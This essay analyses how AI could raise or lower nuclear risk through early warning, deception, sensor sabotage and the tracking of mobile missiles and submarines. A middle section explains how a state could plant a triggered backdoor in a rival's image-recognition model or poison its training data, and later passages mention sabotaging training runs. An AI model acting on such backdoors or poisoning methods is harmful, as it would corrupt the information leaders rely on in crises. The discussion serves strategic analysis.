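Leaders can blunder into war because they misread what is happening. The optimistic argument is that if AI gives them a more accurate picture sooner, they should make fewer such mistakes. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection if it is properly implemented.

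One way AI could make nuclear war less likely is by improving early warning. Horowitz notes that software that recognised a launch faster would give a leader more time to think before the missiles landed. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster, as when one sensor reports an attack and another doesn't. More reliable warning would also ease an old conflict that Geist and Lohn describe, between being ready to retaliate under attack and not retaliating because of a malfunction.

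Ordinary surveillance could also make nuclear war less likely, because rivals have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a state that can't prepare one in secret. Geist and Lohn imagine that allies who see more would need less protection, so the United States could keep a smaller arsenal, which would reassure its enemies. For this to happen, they write, all sides need equivalent access to intelligence and genuinely benign intentions, and officials' confidence in the system must be well founded.

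Nuclear-armed states seem unlikely to meet all three conditions. North Korea has nothing like the NRO's satellite fleet, and a state with much weaker intelligence than its rival would probably feel exposed rather than reassured. Accurate intelligence about a hostile plan would not be reassuring either. The public does not know how accurate the American models are. Even justified confidence could backfire, since a leader who thought he could predict his rival's reactions might take risks he would have avoided if he were less sure.

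Lin himself gives the best objection to the early-warning half. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, and the screens showed a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have declared the attack real, because a realistic training tape is designed to contain exactly the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside the sensor data to catch the error. Better analysis does not help when the input is false, and a saboteur could deliberately cause the same problem by planting a convincing alert.

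Developers would also have to train an AI early-warning system on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, worries more about errors in neighbouring systems, such as conventional surveillance networks and the language models that help write assessments, than about errors in the warning system itself. An error in one of these systems could affect the information a leader uses to make a nuclear decision, and the leader might not know that AI had shaped it. Shanahan accepts that AI can improve warning, but thinks the risks outweigh the benefits once it greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or takes people out of them.

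In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) says that all the scenarios in which AI is stabilising depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which states seldom have. That seems right about surveillance used to reassure an adversary, but too sweeping about early warning. A state can benefit from a warning system that makes fewer mistakes without its enemy's trust, as long as the enemy doesn't interfere with the system.

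Geist and Lohn mention one possible remedy, which is to give the adversary a copy of the algorithm that advises on escalation so that it could see what would provoke a response. This would require a great deal of trust, and they call it highly optimistic. The adversary might use its copy to go as far as it could without the algorithm recommending a response, or to work out how to fool the algorithm.

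### AI for the hider

Both arguments so far assume that AI will make forces easier to see. Edward Geist came to doubt this, and in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* he argues that AI may do as much for deception as for detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view as AI acting like a "fog of war machine", which would keep counterforce attacks unreliable and so preserve deterrence. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains that Geist means systems that combine fake images and recordings, false radio signals and radar deception, rather than a single device.

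He argues that the seeker depends on data that the hider partly controls. A state decides where its trucks park, what covers them and which radios they use. It can also train its own recognition models and test disguises on them. If fooling a model takes less effort than improving one, the hider keeps up or gets ahead. The hider has the easier task anyway, because it needs only some of its weapons to survive, while an attacker needs to find nearly all of them.

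Participants at the second RAND workshop, in 2017, had a version of this dispute. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In that technique, one model produces fakes and a second is trained to detect them, which makes the fakes increasingly realistic. This group thought that most learning systems were inherently vulnerable to such manipulation, and that states would use it to keep their launchers hidden. The people who knew most about AI were apparently more doubtful that it could find launchers. AI has improved enormously since then, but states can use the improvements to hide launchers as well as to search for them. AI Frontiers describes recent Chinese war games in which the two sides' AI systems try to distort each other's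 picture of the battle.

Deception can hide an attack as well as a launcher, which weakens this argument. Geist and Lohn give the example of a state that believes it has found a pattern of launches and flight paths that its enemy's AI will classify as harmless. That state might think, perhaps wrongly, that it could strike first and escape retaliation. Deception is therefore stabilising when it protects launchers but destabilising when it targets warning systems, though the techniques may be much the same.

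A state that hides its launchers may also doubt its own disguise, because it can test a decoy against its own models but not against the enemy's secret ones. That doubt gives it a reason to move the launchers or prepare to fire, even if uncertainty about where they are gives an attacker a reason to hold back. Geist's argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that AI will make a first strike attractive, but only a partial answer to the fear that it will make states nervous.

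### When an attack on a sensor looks like the start of a nuclear war

A state that can't hide its launchers well enough might attack the equipment used to find them. At the third RAND workshop, the organisers asked participants, including some from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, how they would defeat an enemy's AI tracking system. Participants suggested attacking the sensors and the communications network rather than the AI. Chen and Zhu also listed attacks on detection devices among the possible responses. Specialists in both Washington and Beijing have therefore considered this countermeasure, which is dangerous because of entanglement.

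*Escalation through Entanglement*, a 2018 article by James Acton cited by SIPRI, argues that vulnerable command systems raise the risk of an unplanned nuclear war. Some equipment serves both nuclear and conventional operations, such as the American early-warning satellites, which can also trigger missile defences. An enemy would want to disable these satellites in a conventional war, and also just before a nuclear attack. If the victim misjudges which is happening, it may put its nuclear forces on alert or even use them.

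SIPRI would call this inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses its rival's threshold without expecting to. It differs from an accident because all the equipment may have worked and all the orders may have been carried out as intended. The threshold is often vague. Russia and the United States reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first against a broad range of threats, including some non-nuclear ones, while China says it would use them only after a nuclear attack.

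AI targeting systems make the satellites that feed them more valuable in a conventional war, so an enemy has more reason to attack those satellites. An attacker can also interfere with data or software, which leaves less obvious traces than a missile strike. AI may also carry out the attacks itself. Lin imagines an AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the country that loses them may see a threat to its nuclear deterrent, even though neither country has put any AI into its nuclear command system.

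A state whose satellite has been blinded can wait before responding, at least if it has submarines safely at sea. The blinding kills nobody, and if no warheads arrive within the flight time of a missile, it probably wasn't the start of a nuclear attack. Lin argues that a false indication of attack is more dangerous for a state that depends on missiles in silos, because it may feel obliged to launch them on warning, before incoming warheads destroy them. Scrapping those missiles would remove that pressure, though Lin doesn't take a position on whether to do it.

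Waiting is much less attractive to a state that has a small nuclear force and suspects the enemy has already located it. Such a state has options short of launching, and would probably move its launchers out of their garrisons. The enemy would see them leave if its own satellites were still working.

### Horowitz on who takes the risk

All four arguments depend on how confident a state is that its weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz argues that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike forces, the more likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A confident state doesn't need a faster warning system that it can't fully trust, but one that fears losing its deterrent may accept it. On this reasoning, North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, should find automation more tempting than the United States, where senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI at the core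 of nuclear operations.

This is plausible, but the claim is about how close states let AI come to a launch decision, and it shouldn't be extended to intelligence gathering. The United States is confident in its submarines, yet it has the most extensive published programme for finding things with AI. Russia also fits the claim poorly, since it has a large nuclear arsenal but has pursued the underwater drone now called Poseidon. Horowitz explains Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons mainly by Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which is a different cause. He also thinks autocracies may like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might turn against them. He treats the matter as an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

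If he is right, the danger described by the tracking argument is greater. One state uses AI to search for its rival's launchers and considers this ordinary intelligence work. The rival loses confidence, so it hands more of its warning system to software. The search therefore makes the rival's alarms less reliable, which is bad for both states.

Horowitz also expects the danger to change as people get used to the technology. At first they trust it too much and stop looking for its mistakes. After some failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves, and ignore it when it could have exposed a false alarm. With more experience, their trust should roughly match its performance. Participants in RAND's workshops similarly agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible. But this assumes that performance stays stable long enough for people to learn how reliable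 the technology is, and a saboteur can change its performance suddenly.

### Quiet corruption in peacetime, blinding in a crisis

Suppose a state plants a backdoor in a rival's image-recognition model, meaning a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model works normally except that it overlooks any launcher with a certain pattern on its roof. This is of little use to the saboteur outside a crisis, and by the time one comes the backdoor may no longer work. The rival might remove it by chance when retraining the model. If the rival discovers it, the saboteur loses the advantage and the rival will start checking everything else. The saboteur can't test the backdoor very often either, because every test gives someone a chance to notice it.

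Geist and Lohn point out that an adversary can corrupt training data without breaking into any system, by deliberately behaving in ways that set false precedents. A missile brigade could leave its garrison by the same road every month for years, training the other side's models to classify the movement as an exercise. In a war it could take a different road, or use the familiar routine to cover a real deployment.

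If an attacker does break in, the victim may struggle to tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage. Copying pictures from a rival's archive requires access and usually some hidden software, known as an implant, and deleting or altering them requires much the same. Investigators who find the implant may be able to work out what it has done so far, but they can't tell from it what its owner was planning. Governments expect to find foreign spies in their networks and mostly put up with them. They would take a very different view of an implant meant to switch off their satellites' image analysis on the eve of a war, but it can look identical to one meant for spying.

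In peacetime, a state with an implant in a rival's systems has a good reason to keep it for spying, since sabotage would reveal it and end the flow of information. In a crisis, blinding the rival's sensors for even a few hours gives an immediate advantage, so secrecy hardly matters. The implant may also soon lose its value, because a nervous rival will disconnect networks and inspect its software. Its owner is then under pressure to use it early. A victim that finds the implant during the crisis has hours rather than months to decide what it was for.

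The attacker's motive may be entirely defensive. A state that blinds a satellite tracking its mobile missile launchers is trying to preserve its second-strike capability. But to the satellite's operators, the sudden loss of imagery looks like the start of an attack.

### What an alarm means after tampering

A hypothetical example can show how much the possibility of tampering changes the value of a warning. Suppose there are a million nights of crisis, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear attack. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 nights without one. On average, it would detect 990 of the 1,000 attacks and raise 999 false alarms on the other 999,000 nights, so about half of its alerts would be real.

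If there is also a 1 percent chance, on any quiet night, that someone has planted an alert, there will be about 10,000 more false alerts, and the 990 real ones will be scattered among roughly 12,000. The chance that an alert means an attack then falls to about 8 percent, which is still worrying when the attack would be nuclear. A leader who believes in that 1 percent chance will doubt alerts just as much even if nobody has planted any. That belief might stop a launch in response to a false alarm, but it might also persuade an attacker that its victim would ignore a real one.

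Sabotage also makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. A system that has not been sabotaged misses only 10 attacks over about 998,000 nights without an alarm, so the chance of an attack on such a night is about 1 in 100,000. Suppose instead that half of all attacks begin by blinding the sensor without its operators noticing, perhaps by replaying the previous day's pictures. Those 500 attacks raise no alarm, and the system misses 5 of the other 500. The chance of an attack on a night without an alarm rises to about 1 in 2,000, roughly 50 times what it was.

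If the operators do notice the blinding, they should suspect an attack more strongly when the sensor rarely fails on its own. An attack is the cause of about 5 percent of outages if the sensor fails innocently on 1 night in 100, but about a third if it fails innocently on only 1 night in 1,000.

Real leaders would have to guess all of these figures, because they have no record of nuclear attacks to draw on. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses matter. A small change in the suspected rate of tampering affects the result more than almost any improvement in the detector. For example, raising detection from 99 to 100 percent would barely change the 8 percent.

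### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, an idea they call "mutually assured AI malfunction" after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to Perry World House's summary, they worry that a great power close to building superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could give its rivals a reason to attack first. If each side could reliably cripple the other's project, neither would gain by racing ahead.

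The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. A state can show its rival a missile without losing it, but if it reveals an implant in the rival's systems, the rival will remove it. A threat to bomb a data centre doesn't have this problem, but carrying out the threat would be an act of war.

The proposal creates an entanglement problem like the one with satellites, because intelligence systems may share models and buildings with the projects under threat. The Maven Smart System's language models came from a commercial AI company, and the secret launcher-finding project used data in a commercial cloud. Lin points out, in a discussion of arms control, that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs. A saboteur trying to stop a training run could therefore disable a rival's image analysis by mistake. The rival would lose part of its view of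 enemy missiles and have to decide whether the saboteur intended this.

Sharing also weakens the usual protection against a planted alert, which is to check a second source. In the worked example, an alarm from a second, untampered sensor of the same quality would raise the probability that an attack is real from 8 percent to about 99 percent. But if both sensors send their data through the same corrupted model, a planted alert appears on both, and the second alarm raises the probability only to about 9 percent.

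## Calculations of whether AI can find mobile missiles and submarines

A nuclear-armed state has more reason to fear for its hidden weapons if a rival could find them. Outsiders can estimate much of this without access to secret systems, because it depends on how fast a missile truck drives, how much ground a radar satellite covers and how far away a sensor can detect a submarine. RAND's discouraging estimate for mobile launchers is at least eight years old, and since then satellites have become cheaper and image recognition much better.

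### Four steps to a mobile launcher

Strategists say an attacker "holds a launcher at risk" if it could destroy the launcher whenever it chose. Destroying a moving launcher takes four steps. A sensor must detect an object, and software or an analyst must identify it as a launcher and not, for example, a fuel tanker. The attacker must then keep track of it among other vehicles and send its position to a weapon that can arrive before the launcher moves away. The launcher survives if any step fails. If each step worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 81 percent of the time.

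AI helps most with identification, and it shortens the delay between taking an image and reporting what it shows. It can also help with tracking, by matching a truck in one image to the same truck in the next. It can't make satellites pass overhead more often, let them see through mountains or shorten a missile's flight time.

### A thousand false alarms

Suppose software cuts the images of a region into a million tiles, and 100 of them contain a launcher. A model that detects 99 percent of launchers and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other tiles will flag about 99 launchers and about 1,000 tiles without one, so only one alert in 11 is real. Analysts checking every alert by eye, at the speed of the reviewers in Cannaday and colleagues' missile-site search, would need about 23 minutes. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel about 15 kilometres.

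A second sensor could check the first sensor's detections instead. If the two sensors' errors were independent, keeping only the detections they share would leave 98 launchers and about one false alarm. But if one sensor's model misclassifies a timber lorry as a launcher, the other's may well do the same.

The result also depends on how much ordinary traffic there is. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that a model that mistook 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That is ten times the ratio in the example, even with an error rate ten times lower. The figures imply about a million other vehicles for each launcher, which is plausible for a large country with busy roads.

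These error rates assume that the model works as well in use as it did in testing. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment in which a target-recognition program failed under new conditions. Engineers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When they tested it on several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time. Its output indicated a 90 percent success rate, so a commander relying on it would have had no warning that anything was wrong.

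A state can make its mobile launchers even harder to identify. It can use decoys, but making the real launcher look ordinary may be cheaper. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would be carried in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have picked it out from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. Decoys also work against radio receivers. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to produce the fake traffic.

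A state may also save its best tricks for a war, so that the other side's models never train on them. In the 1991 Gulf War, incoming missiles broke up by accident as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers needed eleven software changes to fix the problem, and there would not be time for that many in the hours before a nuclear strike.

### How many satellites it would take

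Satellites with optical cameras can't find mobile missiles and submarines on their own, because night and cloud limit their usable view of the ground to about 30 percent of all hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, and found that all four were in daylight and mostly clear of cloud at the same time for only 64 hours that year. An attacker could wait for such an hour, but the wait would get longer with each additional site.

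Continuous tracking therefore needs radar, both SAR and ground moving target indication (GMTI). SAR produces images and works best on stationary objects. GMTI detects vehicles by the slight frequency change their motion causes in the radar echo, so it can't detect a parked launcher. An attacker would want satellites that could do both, and enough of them that one was nearly always overhead.

In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which costs proposals for the US Congress, worked out what this would require. Fetter and Sankaran summarise its results:

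| Design | Share of the time it could watch a given area | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 21 satellites, pictures at 1-metre resolution | 20 to 40 percent | $66 billion to $95 billion over 20 years |
| The same 21, detecting fairly fast vehicles | 40 to 67 percent, on the most optimistic assumptions | Included above |
| 88 satellites, pictures at 1-metre resolution | 75 percent | About $1 billion for each extra satellite |
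| 300 satellites, pictures at 0.1-metre resolution | 75 percent | About $1 billion for each extra satellite |

Even the two larger designs would leave a launcher unwatched for a quarter of the time, which might be long enough for it to drive between shelters.

Individual radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, with a resolution of up to 0.25 metres. Each weighs 85 kilograms, so launching one costs about $130,000 at the $1,500 a kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for a large modern rocket. But each covers only about a hundredth of the area that one of the Budget Office's satellites would have covered in the same time. A hundred of them would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, which is not much less than the single large satellite they would replace. Inflation since 2007 makes the comparison somewhat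 more favourable to the small satellites, and building thousands would presumably lower the price further. Many small satellites would also observe each place more often and from more angles, and would be harder to shoot down. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

Launchers can also hide in mountains, which cast radar shadows because radar satellites look sideways. The AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that many Russian and Chinese patrol routes run through mountains for this reason. More satellites at more angles would shrink the shadows, though deep valleys might stay in shadow. He describes other ways to hide, drawing partly on MacDonald's 2025 paper *Tracking mobile missiles*. Crews can take shelter whenever a satellite is due. Jammers can drown out the radar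 echo, but this reveals where the jammers are. Wire mesh over a road blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and a layer of cloth on top blocks cameras too. Pimpale thinks a state could put up such covers within months.

### From a sighting to a hit

Pimpale estimates that radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in that time, so if it can go in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. After five minutes the circle is only about 35 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay. This is the best argument for the on-board processing that Pierson wants, since every minute saved reduces the area an attacker has to search or bomb.

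The missile's flight time also adds to the delay. Missiles fired from silos or submarines usually take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, while the launcher can keep driving. The attacker could respond by firing enough warheads to cover everywhere the launcher might have gone. Suppose, for illustration, that one warhead wrecks any launcher within three kilometres. If the launcher has to stay on a single road, 30 minutes of driving puts it somewhere on a 40-kilometre stretch, which seven warheads would cover. If it can leave the road, the attacker needs at least 44. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on one road and at least several dozen for one that can move more freely. By the illustrative figures, attacking a hundred launchers would take between 700 and 4,400 warheads.

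A quicker missile would need fewer. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a submarine close to the coast could fire on a low, flat path and hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in about ten minutes, when the circle would cover about 140 square kilometres. These circles are the worst case for the attacker, because a crew that has parked for the night and doesn't know a missile is coming will still be there when it lands.

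Another solution is to send the missile new coordinates while it is flying. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the link or divert the warhead. Ballistic warheads also can't steer once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. A state that wanted to use live tracking in an attack would therefore have to build new missiles, and its enemy could try to sabotage the link as well as the rest of the system.

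### Finding all of them

Destroying most of a rival's launchers is not enough if the remaining ones can destroy a few cities. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of locating each of 100 launchers, independently of the others. The chance of locating all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, and on average five would escape. To have even a 50 percent chance of locating all 100, the attacker would need a 99.3 percent chance of locating each one.

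Against ten launchers, the same 95 percent chance of finding each one gives a 60 percent chance of finding them all. That is much more dangerous for a small nuclear power, though a leader who attacked it would still run a 40 percent risk of leaving at least one missile to fire back.

Real searches aren't independent, however. If one kind of netting hides a launcher from the model, it probably hides every launcher under that netting, and if it fails, all of them are exposed. Linked outcomes raise both the chance that the attacker finds everything and the chance that it misses a great many. The attacker would have trouble telling beforehand which to expect.

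Much of this arithmetic does not matter if the launchers are still in their garrisons, where Pimpale says Russia and China keep them in peacetime. Change detection, the easier task, could show the crews preparing to leave. Fetter and Sankaran worry about this ability. A state that sees its enemy's launchers about to scatter, and believes war is coming anyway, may think it has a last chance to destroy them. An intelligence system could therefore create an incentive to strike first even if it never tracks a moving launcher.

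### Submarines

An American missile submarine can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still be within range of targets in Russia. Whether that area can be searched depends most on how far away a sensor can detect the submarine, which for most sensors is a few kilometres or less.

Sound is the exception. A layer of the deep ocean traps it and carries it for hundreds of miles. During the Cold War the United States laid lines of underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass to get within range of American targets. The microphones gave a rough position, and aircraft and other submarines then closed in. When the Soviet navy acquired longer-range missiles, it kept its submarines in defended waters near home, known as bastions, but the Americans followed them there, towing microphones and tapping undersea cables. Pimpale quotes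 a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

That advantage is probably gone. Submarines are now so quiet that the ocean's noise covers them, and better microphones don't help because they pick up that noise too. Navies have turned to active sonar, which can find even a silent submarine by sending out a low-frequency pulse and listening for the echo. Pimpale puts the sonar's range at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres, and the pulse reveals the searching ship's position. In 2018 a retired US naval intelligence officer said that the navy could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines in a crisis, and analysts generally consider those submarines noisier than Russia's.

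The other signals are weaker. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times more sensitive to reach ten times as far. Ordinary magnetic sensors have a range of a few hundred metres against a submarine built to have reduced magnetism. The best superconducting sensors might reach a few kilometres, and the theoretical limit is around ten kilometres. Natural variations in the Earth's field are many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest signals these sensors can register. Gravity sensors would reach a few hundred metres at best.

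Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour, carrying a reliable sensor with a range of five kilometres, would sweep a strip ten kilometres wide and cover 28,800 square kilometres a day. Checking the whole patrol area once a day would take about 10,000 such drones in the air at all times, roughly the number of commercial aircraft in flight at any moment. It would take about 100,000 slower underwater drones, roughly the number of ships at sea. Even a daily check would not be enough, because a submarine moving at only five knots could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres a day after it was found.

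Such sensors would be much more useful in a narrow strait, or for following a submarine that someone had already found. But an underwater drone following the submarine would need nuclear power to keep up for weeks, and the submarine could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

Machine learning ought to help find submarines by separating their faint signals from the background, but there is little public evidence that it does. Pimpale expects it to extend the range of sonar but gives no measured gain. He suspects that submarines would keep their advantage even after a great deal of progress in sonar alone. Fetter and Sankaran say that learning algorithms, underwater drones and quantum sensors together could conceivably improve tracking, but that nobody has proved this in operation. Navies may have better results that they keep secret.

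Specialists disagree about whether technology will favour submarines or the forces hunting them. Pimpale writes that Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones would help the hunters, though without examining each technology in depth. Stefanick did examine them in depth in 2025 and concluded that submarines had more to gain over the next 20 years.

### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

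Pimpale accepts that no state could disarm a major nuclear rival today, but he argues that the obstacle has been cost and that AI could remove it. He suggests that by the mid-2030s AI may do most of the design, software and paperwork in military projects, and cut the cost of developing and building hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford thousands of satellites to find submarines and launchers, and enough interceptors to stop whatever missiles survived its attack. Stopping a missile currently costs more than building one. If an interceptor cost $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, the state with the interceptors would win a spending race.

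Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold saving is the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. AI might do much of that work, but even if it did all of it for free, the remaining costs would be 31 to 51 percent of the original, so the price would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting manufacturing costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies that some of this cost is also office work, and that components are overpriced for the same reason as rockets. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. That is a fair point about components made in small numbers, but a constellation of thousands of satellites would already spread its design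 costs over many units, leaving AI less to save.

Pimpale is bolder about missile defence, estimating that 100,000 interceptors in orbit could cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a study of the American plan for such weapons, puts the initial cost of several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. If the low cost goes with the low number and the high cost with the high number, each interceptor would cost roughly $10 million, about 50 times Pimpale's figure. AI might lower the cost somewhat, but a 50-fold reduction seems unlikely. Interceptors also fall out of orbit, so the owner has to keep replacing them. And Stein and colleagues think that Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures.

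Physics limits how well cheap satellites can find submarines. Pimpale proposes using radar to detect the wake that a submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers that can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran write that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect those if it focused on the right spot, but its images are about ten times coarser when it scans a wide area. A submarine at a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots raises no detectable waves at all, and building more satellites won't change that. Lasers are the stronger part of Pimpale's proposal because they don't depend on waves, but cloud and sea ice block them. An attacker could wait for clear skies, as Pimpale suggests, but would need them over every submarine on patrol at once.

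Pimpale's other large assumption is that AI will make research fast. This is best supported for software, because AI already writes a great deal of code. He concedes that progress will at some point depend on how quickly people can run physical experiments, and that factories rely on unwritten know-how. Even with excellent AI, he expects a new submarine to take five to seven years and a new satellite at least a year or two. The whole surveillance system might take two to four years, while the defender could cover its roads with mesh and cloth in months, without any AI.

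Pimpale answers that the defender won't build covers against satellites it doesn't know about, so the attacker might hide radar equipment in an ordinary communications network such as Starlink. In the easiest version of the attack he describes, the defender is also taken completely by surprise, while its launchers are in their garrisons and only a few of its submarines are at sea. But he says that missile defence makes the scheme viable, and that nobody can disguise a large constellation of interceptors. A rival that watched 100,000 of them go into orbit would presumably send its launchers and submarines out and keep them out, and the attacker would lose the surprise that made its task manageable.

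The plan must include missile defence, because a single missed submarine could carry 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of a hit, so on average they would stop about 24 warheads out of 80 or more.

His scenario is therefore unlikely on the timetable he gives, at least against Russia or China. An attacker might need little of what he describes to disarm a smaller arsenal with few launchers and no submarines at sea. His options for a state that is falling behind include poisoning the leader's training data and sabotaging its training runs, but he notes that these would help only if used early.

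### Allison and Herzog's model of hiding and detection

States also use satellites and AI to look for nuclear weapons that don't exist yet. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the contest between a government building a bomb in secret and the inspectors and intelligence agencies trying to catch it. Their index is a subtraction:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

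The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) compares P, the builder's ability to conceal its programme at time t, with D, the world's ability to detect it. A secret programme is more likely to succeed when the index is positive, while detection has the advantage when it is negative.

Concealment follows an S-shaped curve, with rapid growth that later levels off, because commercial AI improves quickly and anyone can use it. A chatbot built to help engineers might also help a small team do work that once needed many specialists and a conspicuous factory. Detection, by contrast, improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. For example, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and governments gave them wider powers only after it was discovered.

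Allison and Herzog start concealment at 20 and detection at 50, so the index begins at −30. They chose these numbers to reflect a general view that detection is ahead today, and they call the model a heuristic, not a prediction. Nobody has measured either quantity. They say the gap and how fast it changes are more important than the starting values, but when the index turns positive depends heavily on where it starts. If concealment doubles every two years and detection stays at 50, concealment overtakes detection after about two years and eight months from a start of 20, and two years later than that from a start of 10. The model is useful for comparing policies, such as investing in detection now or after the next scandal, but not for predicting when secret programmes will become hard to find.

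Allison and Herzog make the opposite assumption from Pimpale about which side AI will speed up. Pimpale expects it to speed up the searching side, because he imagines a superpower building its own satellites as fast as it can. Allison and Herzog expect it to speed up the hiding side, because their searchers include international inspectors who may wait years for permission to use a new algorithm. Neither case closely resembles Russia or China hiding its missile trucks. Either country might fall behind the United States in AI, but it can still hide its trucks without AI, for example by hanging netting over roads.

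## What recent wars show about AI-assisted searches for missiles and aircraft

Iran hides its missile trucks too, many of them in tunnels. Israel tried to destroy them in June 2025 and again, with the United States, in 2026. Although Iran has no nuclear warheads, these campaigns are the closest there has been to a real test of whether a military using modern surveillance can find and destroy a mobile missile force. Many of the launchers survived, though not always because the attackers had failed to find them.

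### Iran's launchers

In the twelve-day war of June 2025, one of Israel's main aims was to destroy Iran's missile launchers before they could fire, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said it had destroyed more than half of them. Israel also had help that AI can't provide, including agents who had smuggled drones into Iran beforehand. There is no public count of the launchers AI found.

Iran seems to have recovered quickly. In Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, says Iran had fully rebuilt its arsenal by the start of the second war on 28 February 2026. An unsigned analysis, *Iran's Military Capabilities After 40 Days of War* (2026), puts the number of ballistic-missile launchers before that war at about 470, but that figure is at best a rough guide.

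On 9 March President Trump told CBS News that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". By early April, US intelligence thought that about half of the launchers were intact, while Israeli officials thought about 25 percent were operational, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*. Much of the gap comes from launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed. The American figure included them, as Kogan (2026) notes in *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*, while the Israeli figure left them out. If Iran started with 470 launchers, the two estimates differ by nearly 120.

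A month later, the American estimate had risen. Classified assessments from early May estimated that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers, according to *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer. The Washington Post reported 75 percent. Iranian crews had been digging launchers out of bombed bunkers and reusing them, but the April figure already included buried launchers, so this can't explain the rise. The agencies may at first have overestimated how many launchers the strikes destroyed, Iran may have repaired or replaced some, or the two assessments may have counted different things.

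Ynet (2026) reported that in April US officials were struggling to work out how many launchers had been inside the bunkers the US had bombed. Satellite images can show a collapsed tunnel entrance but not what is behind it, whether a model or an analyst examines them. Missiles are no easier to count, and the latest American estimate, from November, is between 1,500 and 2,500. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

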